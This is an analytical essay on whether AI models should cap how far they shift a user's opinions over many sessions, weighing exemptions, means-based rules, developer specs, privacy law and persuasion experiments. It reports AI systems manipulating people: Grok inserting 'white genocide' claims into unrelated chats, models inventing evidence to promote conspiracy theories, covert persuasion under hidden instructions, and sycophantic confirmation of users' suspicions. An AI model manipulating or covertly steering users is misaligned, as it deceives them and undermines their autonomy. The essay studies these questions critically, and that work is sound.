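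Arguing the other way could easily go too far. In their first experiment, Costello and colleagues had an AI promote a conspiracy theory to participants. They then revealed that the AI had misled the participants and used a second AI conversation to rebut its false claims. Belief in the theory fell 19.2 points from its peak and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. If counterarguments had the same relative effect on Maya, they would lower her by about 14 points to 42, which is 4 points below where she would have been alone. The real effect would probably be smaller, because nobody would tell her she had been deceived. Still, an assistant that tries to return someone to a particular number has to know how far it has moved them and how strongly they will react.

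The cap also gives priority to whichever arguments come first. If fairly weak arguments have used up the 10 points over 25 sessions, the assistant has to hold back when a good independent study of the measure comes up in session 26. A neighbour who has never discussed the measure with the assistant would get a full answer about the same study on the same day.

Supporters can fairly reply that this objection goes too far. Defenders of nudges, which steer people by changing how choices appear, have long argued that every way of presenting options favours some of them, but some ways may still be less intrusive than others. The assistant could answer Maya's question about rents in full, stop volunteering arguments, and tell her that it has probably moved her by about 10 points and that the voter guide is a good place to check. This would still influence her, but probably less than another month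 of advocacy, and she could see it happening.

One test of a hidden influence in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is whether people would reject it if they learned of it, so that it stopped working. If Maya learned that her assistant had been trimming its answers because of her score, she would probably be annoyed and look for what it had left out. A cap that the assistant disclosed would pass this test more easily. But disclosing an influence makes it more honest, not necessarily smaller. In *Just the Facts*, as the table above shows, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds didn't detectably weaken its effect.

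### Rivals without a cap

Maya can also get opinions from campaigns, television, her brother-in-law and other assistants, and none of their influence is capped. A developer that caps its own assistant's influence may just leave more room for theirs.

Assistants differ greatly in how they use their influence. In May 2025, as Velez and colleagues recount, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Costello and colleagues later asked four models, since superseded, to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied, and raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory, and lowered belief by 14 points. A cap on GPT-5.2 alone would have limited the only one of the four models that moved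 people towards the truth.

There is also some evidence that accurate assistants can outcompete misleading ones. Costello and colleagues had participants write mock social media posts before and after talking with an AI. The share who would post in support of a theory fell by about 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it, but rose by at most 9 points after the AI argued for it. The researchers suggest that corrections may therefore have an advantage where bots compete, even if both sides are equally good at changing private beliefs. A cap on the accurate bots would reduce that advantage.

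A company can reasonably ask what limiting its assistant's honest influence would achieve if others would influence the user instead. The usual reply is that other people's bad conduct doesn't excuse one's own, just as a doctor who takes money from drug companies can't defend himself by saying that his colleagues do too. That is a good argument against deception, which is wrong whatever rivals do. But explaining a budget honestly isn't wrong, so the same argument is a weak reason to limit how much of it the assistant does. If Maya would only switch to a less accurate assistant, or hear more from the people who printed the leaflet, the limit may leave her worse off.

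A law that applied to every assistant would deal with the rival assistants but not the leaflets. The assistants that behave worst may also lose some users to competitors. When Velez and colleagues secretly had a chatbot argue against its users' views, those users became slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

### Exemptions

Supporters can try to save the cap by exempting facts, limiting it to contested questions of value, or limiting it to influence that the user didn't request. To see what each change would do, suppose the tracker could divide Maya's 12 points by source.

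| Source of the influence | Maya asked for it | The assistant volunteered it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate facts | 5 points | 2 points |
| Arguments about values | 3 points | 2 points |

If facts are exempt, 5 points count towards the cap. The exemption answers the objection about correcting errors, since the assistant could tell Maya that the library will stay open, however much that changes her view. But carefully selected true facts can mislead. Costello and colleagues found that an AI arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment, even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. An assistant could tell Maya every real drawback of rejecting the measure and no drawback of passing it, and none of the effect would count towards the cap. Someone would also have to decide what a fact is. The text of the measure is one, but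 a forecast that it will lower rents by 3% depends on assumptions that economists dispute.

Capping influence only on contested questions of value has a respectable philosophical basis. Weak paternalism, as Dworkin calls it, allows interference with people's mistakes about facts but not with their values. We may restrain a man who jumps out of a window because he thinks he will float, but not one who jumps because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous. An assistant that freely corrects Maya's factual mistakes but holds back on her values would draw a similar line.

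A cap limited to contested questions requires somebody to decide which questions are contested. If public disagreement is the test, then vaccine safety and the results of some elections are contested, and a campaign can bring a fact under the cap by disputing it loudly enough. If experts decide, somebody has to choose the experts. If the company decides, it quietly gains the power to choose which of its users' opinions it may change without limit. People also judge this poorly when their own views are involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which whether people saw a nudge as manipulative depended on whether it favoured their own politics, so a committee drawn mostly from one side would probably consider its own values uncontroversial.

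Exempting requested influence leaves 4 of Maya's points under the cap. The exemption deals with the man who wants to change his mind about therapy, and the cap would still cover something like the Grok episode. However, unrequested influence may be too small for a cap to matter. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert arguments about universal basic income moved people by 0.034 SD, less than 1 point on Maya's scale. A single open conversation on the subject moved them by 0.36 SD, or 9 points. If an assistant inserts political claims into chats about baseball, a rule against that would be simpler than a tracker.

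This exemption would also let through some of the worst cases. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, users whose suspicions the assistant confirmed, or who received a script to send to a partner, had often asked for that. To catch these cases, a developer would have to distinguish requests for help in thinking from requests for agreement, which depends more on how the assistant responds than on how much the user's views change.

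If facts and requested influence are both exempt, only 2 of Maya's 12 points count toward the cap. A cap of 10 would almost never apply. A cap of 1 or 2 might, but nobody could tell with confidence when Maya had reached it. The tracker can already barely distinguish 12 points from natural drift, and it would now have to separate those 12 into four parts and measure the smallest.

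## Limiting the means of influence instead of the amount

A simpler rule would restrict how the assistant influences Maya, regardless of how many points it moves her. The assistant could move her as far as evidence and argument will take her, but it could not move her at all by lying to her, flattering her or exploiting her fears. This rule would allow some large shifts that a cap would block and forbid some small ones that a cap would allow.

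| What the assistant does | Effect on Maya (points) | 10-point cap | Rule about means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises the budget accurately | +12 | Stops it at 10 | Allows it |
| Invents a statistic | +2 | Allows it | Forbids it |
| Flatters her doubts, so that she stays at 40 instead of drifting to 46 | −6 | Allows it | Forbids it |
| Makes only true points, all of them in favour | +8 | Allows it | Depends on how it treats emphasis |

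A rule about means also doesn't require an estimate of natural drift. A reviewer can show that a statistic is false without knowing what Maya thought in March.

### What makes a means legitimate

The usual defence of argument is that it leaves the decision with the listener. If the assistant tells Maya that the measure would raise $4 million for housing, she can check the figure, decide it doesn't matter, or object that the town would waste the money. The argument persuades her only if she finds it good, whereas flattery would work just as well for a bad measure. In *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate.

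"Bypassing reason" describes manipulation only roughly, though. Someone who believes an invented statistic may still reason well from it, which is why a definition of manipulation has to mention deception separately. Emotion also doesn't always bypass reason. If the measure really would add $200 a month to Maya's rent, the news may rightly alarm her. The philosopher Robert Noggle suggested a more precise test in *Manipulative Actions* (1996). Roughly, a manipulator tries to give someone a belief, desire or emotion that the manipulator considers inappropriate.

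Another philosopher, Moti Gorin, argued in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014) that even good arguments can be manipulative. For example, a campaign consultant might use only sound arguments because they poll best, but switch to lies if those polled better. An AI model could behave the same way if its training rewarded persuasion and true claims usually persuaded. Its messages would look exactly like an honest model's until a false claim worked better. A rule about means may therefore have to cover the assistant's aims, which are much harder to inspect than its messages.

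### Koralus's Socratic assistant

Philipp Koralus, a philosopher at Oxford, has proposed an assistant that would meet this standard. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) starts from a dilemma. People who face complicated decisions without help may be overwhelmed and lose their agency, but if an AI frames their choices, whoever controls the framing may take away their autonomy. Koralus thinks nudging, which at first seemed compatible with liberty, threatens autonomy when AI does it at scale. A nudge in a canteen affects lunch, whereas an assistant that arranges someone's news, purchases and medical options could affect most of what they decide.

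He proposes instead an assistant that acts as a partner in a Socratic dialogue, helping people inquire without leading them to a conclusion chosen in advance. He also wants the search for truth to be decentralised, so that people test ideas for themselves and learn from each other. With Maya, such an assistant might ask how she expects the measure to affect rents and what evidence would change her mind, then help her find that evidence. It would not be a failure if she ended up at 20 or at 90.

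Questions can steer people too. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates leads an uneducated boy to a result in geometry almost entirely by asking questions, and Socrates knew the answer beforehand. An assistant that asks Maya about rents but never about construction costs is choosing what she thinks about. She may also want an answer rather than more questions. Koralus makes a philosophical case for a design, and experiments would be needed to show whether people reason better with it.

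### Developers' published rules

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. Claude is meant to be non-manipulative, that is, to change people's beliefs only through legitimate means such as evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. It is also meant to preserve people's autonomy by encouraging independent thinking and being wary of promoting its own views. The document objects to deliberately vague answers because they are a failure of honesty.

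Their ideal is a friend with expert knowledge who speaks frankly and offers an opinion where it is relevant. Such a friend could have a great deal of influence, and the ideal doesn't require the friend to limit it.

Askell and colleagues also generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, for a reason that counts against a numerical cap. They worry that training Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations might teach it the broader lesson that it cares more about covering itself than about helping. A model trained to go quiet at 10 points could learn the same lesson. But they accept clear rules where errors would be serious or there is reason to doubt the model's judgment. Anyone who doubts that an assistant can judge its own influence could use that exception to defend a cap.

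The first draft of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, came closer to banning influence. It included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind" (OpenAI, *Introducing the Model Spec*). In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) instead tells its models never to steer users to serve the models' own agenda. The assistant should still support people's explorations without trying to influence their conclusions, but users can ask it to persuade them. If someone says that taxes are bad and challenges the assistant to change their mind, it would break the rules by politely refusing.

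OpenAI's examples of steering include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, selective emphasis and refusing to engage with controversial topics. The last example would be a problem for a cap, because an assistant that stopped discussing Maya's ballot measure once it had moved her 10 points would arguably be steering her by OpenAI's standard.

But companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override the rule's neutral default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI holds ChatGPT to a stricter standard. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) includes a commitment not to use the company's own system messages to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. So Maya's protection depends partly on which app she uses.

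This approach also depends on whether models follow the rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which ChatGPT no longer offers, averaged 79% for following OpenAI's rules but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a rule about an assistant's total influence on one user across sessions. OpenAI has updated the Model Spec since October 2025, but the summaries in its *Model Release Notes* don't mention such a rule. The December 2025 update added principles for teenagers, and the August 2026 update covered topics including teenagers' relationships with the assistant and how to handle false premises.

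Microsoft AI released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation in September 2026. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reported that the 37-page draft should guide the development of Microsoft's models from 2027. Its declared aim is to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence. That is a different problem from how an assistant may change a user's mind, and the aim doesn't refer to influence that builds up over sessions.

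### Comparing an assistant's influence with public deliberation

Reviewing every message is slow, and reviewers may disagree about what counts as a fair argument. DeliberationBench, a test Kroner Dale and colleagues based on deliberative polls, instead checks whether people's views change as they do in a good public discussion.

Across 4,088 participants and 65 policy proposals, opinion shifts after the AI conversations correlated positively with those in the earlier polls. A model that steered participants toward particular positions would be unlikely to produce this pattern unless those positions happened to match what the deliberators concluded.

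A correlation can hide a constant slant, however. Suppose that *x* is the shift in the poll on a given proposal and *y* is the shift after talking to an assistant. If

*y* = *a* + *b* × *x*

then the correlation across proposals is a perfect 1 for any value of *a* and any positive *b*. Two imaginary assistants show why this matters.

| Proposal | Deliberative poll | Assistant A (half the shift) | Assistant B (same shift plus 5) |
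|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8 | +4 | +13 |
| 2 | +2 | +1 | +7 |
| 3 | −4 | −2 | +1 |
| 4 | −6 | −3 | −1 |

Both assistants correlate perfectly with the poll. But assistant B adds 5 points of support to every proposal, and on proposal 3 it moves people in the opposite direction from deliberation. A developer using the benchmark would have to check the average gap as well as the correlation.

An average shift also doesn't measure partisan polarisation, which some of the polls reduced and the AI conversations did not. Suppose one party's supporters start at 30 and an equal number of the other's start at 70. Deliberation takes them to 40 and 66, while an assistant takes them to 33 and 73. The overall average rises from 50 to 53 in both cases, but the gap between the parties narrows from 40 points to 26 with deliberation and stays at 40 with the assistant. Sycophancy is one possible reason for the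 real result. Another is that people soften when they meet their opponents, and they don't meet them in a private chat with an AI.

Kroner Dale and colleagues warn developers against using the benchmark as a training target. A model rewarded for reproducing the poll results would learn to move people towards them by whatever means worked, because a misleading argument in the right direction would score as well as an honest one. The benchmark is better suited to finding models whose influence looks odd, so that somebody can read what they wrote. It is also of little use for Maya's ballot measure unless someone has held a deliberative poll on it.

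### Selective emphasis

OpenAI forbids selective emphasis, but a reviewer who reads one message often can't detect it, because every sentence may be true and relevant. Costello and colleagues found that an AI can raise belief in a conspiracy theory even in conversations where its claims are mostly accurate.

Suppose there are equally strong points for and against Maya's measure, and her assistant mentions two of them in each of 30 sessions. A balanced assistant picks a supporting point 50% of the time, and a slanted assistant does so 65% of the time. Both points will favour the measure in 25% of the balanced assistant's sessions and 42% of the slanted assistant's, so a single session is almost no evidence of slant. Over all 30 sessions, the slanted assistant will make about 39 supporting points and 21 opposing ones. A balanced assistant would make 39 or more supporting points in only about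 one of every 70 sets of 30 sessions.

Defenders of a rule about means can therefore apply it to the whole record instead of each message. Reviewing the record is less intrusive than a tracker, because the reviewer needs to know what the assistant said but not what Maya thinks. Pooling thousands of users' conversations about the measure would also be better than testing each user separately. A pooled test could detect a much smaller slant, and separate tests would wrongly flag about one user in 70 even if the assistant were perfectly balanced.

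Balance is hard to define. An equal split would be misleading if the evidence strongly favoured one side, and Maya may have asked mostly about the benefits. OpenAI wants its models to give each view attention in proportion to how widely accepted and well supported it is. That is reasonable, but someone still has to judge the evidence, and economists may disagree in good faith about the effects of a local housing measure.

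Repetition causes problems beyond emphasis. OpenAI gives the example of a user who calmly says that newscasters on television can read his thoughts. In its recommended reply, the assistant acknowledges that he has noticed something that feels meaningful, says it could be coincidence, and asks about times when it didn't happen. That seems a good answer the first time, but probably not if he has said the same thing every night for six weeks. A reviewer who saw only the latest exchange couldn't tell which was the case. Applying a rule about means would require looking at the history here too, but still not a score for how far his beliefs had moved.

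Arguments that the user can't check are harder to classify. If the assistant cites an economic model that Maya can't assess, she can only reason about whether to trust the assistant. People rely on experts like this all the time, so it would be odd to call it manipulation. But the influence is only as legitimate as that trust, and the assistant should at least name its source and say how uncertain the forecast is.

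### Sound arguments at scale

Even an assistant that passed all these checks could make opinion more uniform, because so many people would hear the same arguments from it. If one of those arguments relied on a wrong forecast, the error wouldn't cancel out as it might among many separate advisers. Fewer people would also have doubted the forecast for their own reasons.

Defenders of argument can answer that agreement is not harmful in itself, as when most people accept that smoking causes lung cancer. Good arguments on both sides also probably won't make everyone agree about values, since a tenant and a landlord can accept the same facts about the measure and still vote differently. If one company's model has too much influence, these defenders would prefer more assistants with more varied approaches to one that argues less well.

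That argument is convincing about smoking, where the evidence is overwhelming, but less so about forecasts and other open questions, where nobody yet knows which minority will turn out to be right. Having more assistants would help only if they made different mistakes, and models trained on similar data may well make the same ones.

Anthropic's position gives this worry some support. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be wary of promoting its views partly because it talks to so many people at once. They are happy for a friend to offer a frank opinion, but if Claude offered the same opinion in the same words and for the same reasons, it could have an outsized effect on society. The means would be the same and only the amount of influence would differ, so Anthropic does restrict influence partly by its amount. However, it considers the total across many users, not across one user's sessions.

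## Letting users see the record and set the limit

A developer could also let Maya set the limit. The assistant would keep a record of how her opinions have changed and what it contributed, show it to her when she asks, and limit its influence only if she tells it to. If she sees that the assistant has probably moved her 12 points and is happy with that, it would not impose a limit.

### A limit chosen in advance

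Letting users set the limit largely answers the charge of paternalism, because a company that limits the assistant at Maya's request acts with her consent. Users can also choose what suits them. The man who wants to get over his distrust of therapy can leave the limit off. Someone who is wary of persuasion before an election can set it at 5 points, or apply it only to opinions the assistant volunteers and not to facts.

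Philosophers call this self-binding, which means restricting your own later choices because you expect to choose badly. In Britain, for example, gambling sites must let customers limit their deposits. A customer can lower the limit at once but has to wait at least 24 hours to raise it. People are most tempted to raise the limit halfway through a losing night, and the delay prevents them from doing so until that night is over.

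Maya could set a limit of 10 points in March, and the assistant would tell her in session 25 that she had reached it. If she can switch the limit off with one tap, it only notifies her, which may be all she wants. Having to wait a week to switch it off would give her time to read the voter guide first.

The comparison with gambling is imperfect, though, because a gambler who loses too much usually agrees the next morning that it was too much. In September, Maya thinks 58 is about right, and she knows more about the measure than she did in March, so it isn't obvious that her earlier judgment should override her current one. That is a reason to prefer a short delay to a limit she can't remove. She may also struggle to pick a number, since few people know what a 10-point change in their support for a ballot measure would mean for them in the way they know what losing £200 would mean.

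Few people may check the record or set a limit. The studies of ChatGPT's memory found that users rarely ask it to remember anything, so most seem to let the assistant decide what to store. The people with most to gain may be the least interested, since users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs from Claude tended to rate those conversations well. An optional limit also wouldn't stop an assistant from slightly influencing every voter at once.

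### What the record would show

A useful record includes more than a score. If Maya had asked the assistant to follow the ballot measure, she might see a record like this.

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Earlier view | 40 out of 100 (her own answer, March) |
| Current view | 58 out of 100 (her own answer, September) |
| Estimated influence | +12, probably between 2 and 22 |
| Main contributions | Budget summary (session 4), rent forecast (session 11), reply to her worry about building noise (session 19) |
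| Points the assistant raised | 39 for the measure, 21 against |
| Limit | Off |

If natural drift varies between people by about 10 points, as assumed earlier, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 22. A real tracker might be less accurate than that. Because the range is so wide, Maya would also have to say how sure the assistant should be before it acts. If she sets the limit at 10 and wants to know as soon as she has more likely than not passed it, an estimate just above 10 is enough. For 90% confidence, the estimate has to reach about 23.

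The other rows may help her more. Her answer from March corrects any false memory of what she first thought. The list of contributions lets her reread the budget summary and judge whether it was any good. A count of 39 points for one side and 21 for the other would give her a reason to ask for more on the second.

If she learns only that 12 of her 18 points came from the assistant, she might discount a sound budget analysis because the assistant wrote it. The assistant would also choose which of its contributions to list, and the company has an obvious interest in keeping the number low.

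A cruder design would count exposure instead of changes in belief. Envisioning's *Persuasion Exposure Budgeting*, a short profile from a technology research institute, describes a system that scores each persuasive message on personalisation, emotional manipulation and frequency. The scores add up to a "persuasion budget". When someone nears the threshold, the system can reduce persuasive content for a while, vary the sources or ask for explicit consent before more intense messages. People might eventually set their own preferences and carry them between platforms.

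This needs no baseline and no record of what Maya thinks. But it would give a message she ignored the same score as one that changed her vote, and it would have to track her on every platform to follow her between them. Envisioning rates the idea's technological readiness at 2 out of 9.

### A dossier of opinions

A tracker that follows opinions on many subjects would have to keep a dated file of a person's political, religious and moral views. EU data protection law puts political opinions and religious or philosophical beliefs in a special category, along with health and sexual orientation. A company may process such data only under a few exceptions, and the most relevant here is explicit consent. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that data revealing such facts indirectly also count, so a company couldn't avoid the rule by inferring Maya's politics from her questions.

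These rules favour the version in which the user decides. To impose a cap on every European user, a company would need either everyone's explicit consent, which people can withdraw, or a law that provided another exception. If it waits for Maya to switch the tracker on, it can ask for her consent then. But both the record and the limit would have to be off by default, and most people would never see what a record would have shown. As a compromise, the assistant could notice only that a subject keeps coming up and, after ten conversations about the measure, offer to start a record.

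The list of contributions is probably the most dangerous part of the file. It might show that Maya ignored two arguments about fairness and then changed her view after a rent forecast, which would help a campaign decide what to write to her. The assistant could use the list in the same way if its training had rewarded persuasive answers. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the record out of the text the model receives and adding only an instruction such as "volunteer no opinions on the ballot measure" once Maya reaches her limit.

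Storing the record on Maya's phone would protect it from a breach of the company's servers. But the main assistants run on those servers, so the company would usually still have the chats and could rebuild the record from them. Unless a smaller model on the phone did the estimating, her opinions would go to the company anyway. The people she lives with could also get hold of the phone, and they may care more than any advertiser that she changed her mind.

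Keeping records for only a short time conflicts with the tracker's purpose. Maya's 30 sessions took about six months. If the tracker kept only the last 90 days, it would count about 15 sessions and 6 points of influence, and she would never reach a limit of 10. It could keep the two numbers and delete the conversations they came from, but then she couldn't check them.

Tracking only the topics she chooses looks like the best of these remedies. The file would hold one opinion, and she could delete it after the vote. But she will choose subjects on which she already suspects some influence, and she is most likely to miss gradual influence where she suspects none.

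### Deleting what an assistant remembers

Any promise that Maya can delete her record has to be judged against how deletion works now. Rojas (2026), in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation*, read OpenAI's help pages for ChatGPT and found that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory made from it. Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats, and if the user later turns it back on, ChatGPT may form new memories from them. The option to delete and turn off memory removes the summary but not the chats.

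To remove a fact completely, a user has to delete every source in which it appears, including archived chats and files, and disconnect any app that contains it. Even then, OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging. If a user stops ChatGPT from referring to past chats, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from them for deletion within 30 days. These are OpenAI's stated policies, and an outside test might find that deletion works better or worse. Rojas also points out that ChatGPT can draw on old chats without showing a saved entry, so users can't easily check everything it used in an answer.

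An influence record built on the same system would have the same problem. If Maya deleted the entry on the ballot measure, the company could produce it again unless she also found and deleted every chat about the measure. If she did delete them all, the tracker would lose her view from March and have to start again from 58, with a new allowance of 10 points.

### Limits set by governments

Some governments already limit how AI systems may treat the people who confide in them. China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, cover those that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) lists exclusions, including customer service, work assistance, education and scientific research. The rules probably wouldn't cover an assistant that Maya uses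 for spreadsheets and occasional questions about the town budget.

China's rules require providers to remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the reminder as a measure for users who show signs of dependence, but the full text applies it to everyone, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). When a provider detects over-reliance or addiction, it must also show a prominent notice that the user is talking to an AI. If each of Maya's 30 sessions lasted 15 minutes, she would never see the two-hour reminder, and nothing about her use would look like addiction.

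The rule closest to covering beliefs bans using emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights or interests. It restricts the means of influence but doesn't limit the amount. Providers must also assess the safety of their services at launch and when a service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. In City-Yuwa's translation, the required topics for the assessment include time spent and users' ages but not changes in opinion.

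The same rules forbid content that goes against "socialist core values" and require training data to conform to those values. A government that could order assistants to limit their influence might well exempt the opinions it prefers.

Companies may also respond to a limit by dropping the feature it applies to. ByteDance and Alibaba discontinued the companion features of their chatbots Doubao and Qianwen on the day the rules took effect, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). Tencent had removed its companion features two weeks earlier. A law that required influence tracking might similarly lead some developers to remove memory. Their assistants would then still influence users, but without any tracking.

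*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), a Fudan University comparison based on the draft Chinese rules, argues that American law lets people decide how close to get to an AI and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable. That description of American law still seems broadly right for adults. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found four common themes in state laws: disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, protection of minors, responses to suicidal users, and restrictions on posing as a licensed professional. None of these limits how far an assistant may change an adult's opinions. Several states require reminders that the chatbot is an AI, typically every three hours, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*.

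State laws go further for children, and two of them deal with memory or nearly did. California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, in September 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) analysed the June version of the bill, which would have required children's conversations to be deleted within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to persistent memory. That version would also have barred replies so sycophantic that they were likely to impair a child's autonomy or decisions. The official summary of the final law, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, describes risk assessments and independent audits but doesn't mention the memory default.

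The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) comes closest to a limit on influence through memory. From January 2027, it will forbid chatbots from flattering users under 18, presenting anything to them as a personal opinion, or using personal matters they disclosed more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session. The law defines chatbots broadly enough to include general-purpose assistants, and penalties run up to $25,000 per violation. Companies must also check that a user is an adult before offering these features, so Maya may have to prove her age before her assistant can give her an opinion.

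This law limits influence by restricting the personal information a chatbot can use from earlier sessions, without measuring the influence itself. The restriction could also block helpful uses of memory. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) repeats an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar with peanuts in it. The chatbot may not be allowed to use what it knows about the allergy. The rule might also prevent an influence tracker for teenagers. If a 16-year-old's earlier doubts about her religion count as a personal matter, the assistant couldn't use them in a later session, even to work out that it had influenced her too much.

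A tracker for teenagers would raise another problem if parents controlled it, as they would have controlled memory under the June version of California's bill. Parents could see from the record that their daughter was losing her faith, for example, and set the limit to stop the assistant from discussing it with her.

The EU's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, but only where they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. An honest budget summary that moved Maya 12 points would be lawful, and so might well be an invented statistic that moved her 2 points, because it would be hard to show that the statistic did her significant harm.

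## Whether influence builds up over repeated use

Maya's 12 points came from adding up 30 sessions at 0.4 points each, assuming nothing faded in between. The case for a cap depends on influence building up in roughly this way. If the effect of one conversation has mostly gone by the next, small pushes never add up to much, and a developer would do better to worry about single conversations that change a user's views a lot. The total influence depends on how often a subject comes up, how far each conversation about it moves the user, and how much of that movement lasts.

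### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The field experiment by Velez and colleagues is the closest thing to a direct test. They built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. The participants spent four weeks getting used to an ordinary assistant. In August 2026, the researchers randomly split 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks:

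- 1,422 people had an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone
- 1,106 people kept the ordinary assistant
- 632 people also kept the ordinary assistant, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end

The hidden instructions allowed the assistant to bring up basic income at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation already touched on a subject like jobs, taxes or automation. It could mention the idea in passing and add one or two sentences for or against it. The researchers chose basic income partly because few Americans have settled views on it and everyday conversations about money offer many chances to mention it. They paid all participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

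The assistant still rarely brought up basic income, which appeared in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had not seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. That nearly doubled the share who had seen a mention, but 40% of the group finished the eight weeks without seeing one.

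| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the assistant's side (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in a yes-or-no vote (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical number of words about basic income | 54 per conversation | 212 |

The 95% confidence interval for the covert shift runs from zero to 0.069 SD, and the one-point change in votes is well within the margin of error.

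Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. If the hidden instructions affected only those who had at least one persuasive conversation because of them, the effect on those people was about 0.068 SD, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A sentence or two about basic income in a chat about something else is much less persuasive than a whole conversation about it.

The covert effect also showed no clear growth. The researchers asked everyone the same question about basic income in seven weekly surveys, and the estimated effect ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, never differing reliably from zero. These surveys could have missed a slow build-up, because most of the group had seen no mention for the first five weeks. But the researchers also used each person's earlier chats to predict how many openings they would give the assistant. People in the top third for predicted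 openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but the top third shifted no more than the bottom third. That is some evidence against accumulation, though a difference of about one conversation is a weak test.

The effect may instead have faded within days. It was 0.099 SD among people whose chats had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those with an opening in the previous seven days. People's own behaviour determined which group they were in, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and the researchers ran this comparison only after seeing the results. They had planned another survey four weeks later to see whether the effect lasted, but dropped it because the initial effect was so small.

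On this evidence, a company that secretly told its assistant to slip a political opinion into other conversations would gain little, and some users would notice. People in the covert group were more likely to say the platform felt biased. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on a more polarised issue. A determined company could have more influence by arguing more forcefully or by training the model to persuade, at a greater risk of getting caught.

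The experiment tells us much less about someone who keeps asking for advice on the same problem. The covert group had an average of 1.2 persuasive conversations in eight weeks. A woman deciding whether to leave her husband might have more than that in an evening, and she raises the subject herself because she wants to know what the assistant thinks. Her conversations look more like repeats of the open conversation. People seldom discuss politics with an assistant this much, so Maya, who keeps returning to a ballot measure, is an unusual user. In the last week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude, and requests for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues.

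### How long a shift lasts

A side experiment on the same platform provides the most detailed evidence on how influence fades. In July 2026, before the main trial, the researchers randomly assigned each participant's assistant a hidden instruction for about a week, either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. They also paid participants to discuss the subject. The one-sided instruction moved attitudes by 0.168 SD compared with the balanced one. The researchers then removed both instructions and kept asking participants the same questions.

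| Weeks since the first survey | Measured effect (SD) | Effect if 16% fades each week (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Each measurement has a standard error of about 0.04 SD, so the small rise around week 7 is probably noise. By week 9 the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. A steady decline in the effect of 16% a week fits the data reasonably well. The researchers did not preregister this experiment, which is a reason for some caution.

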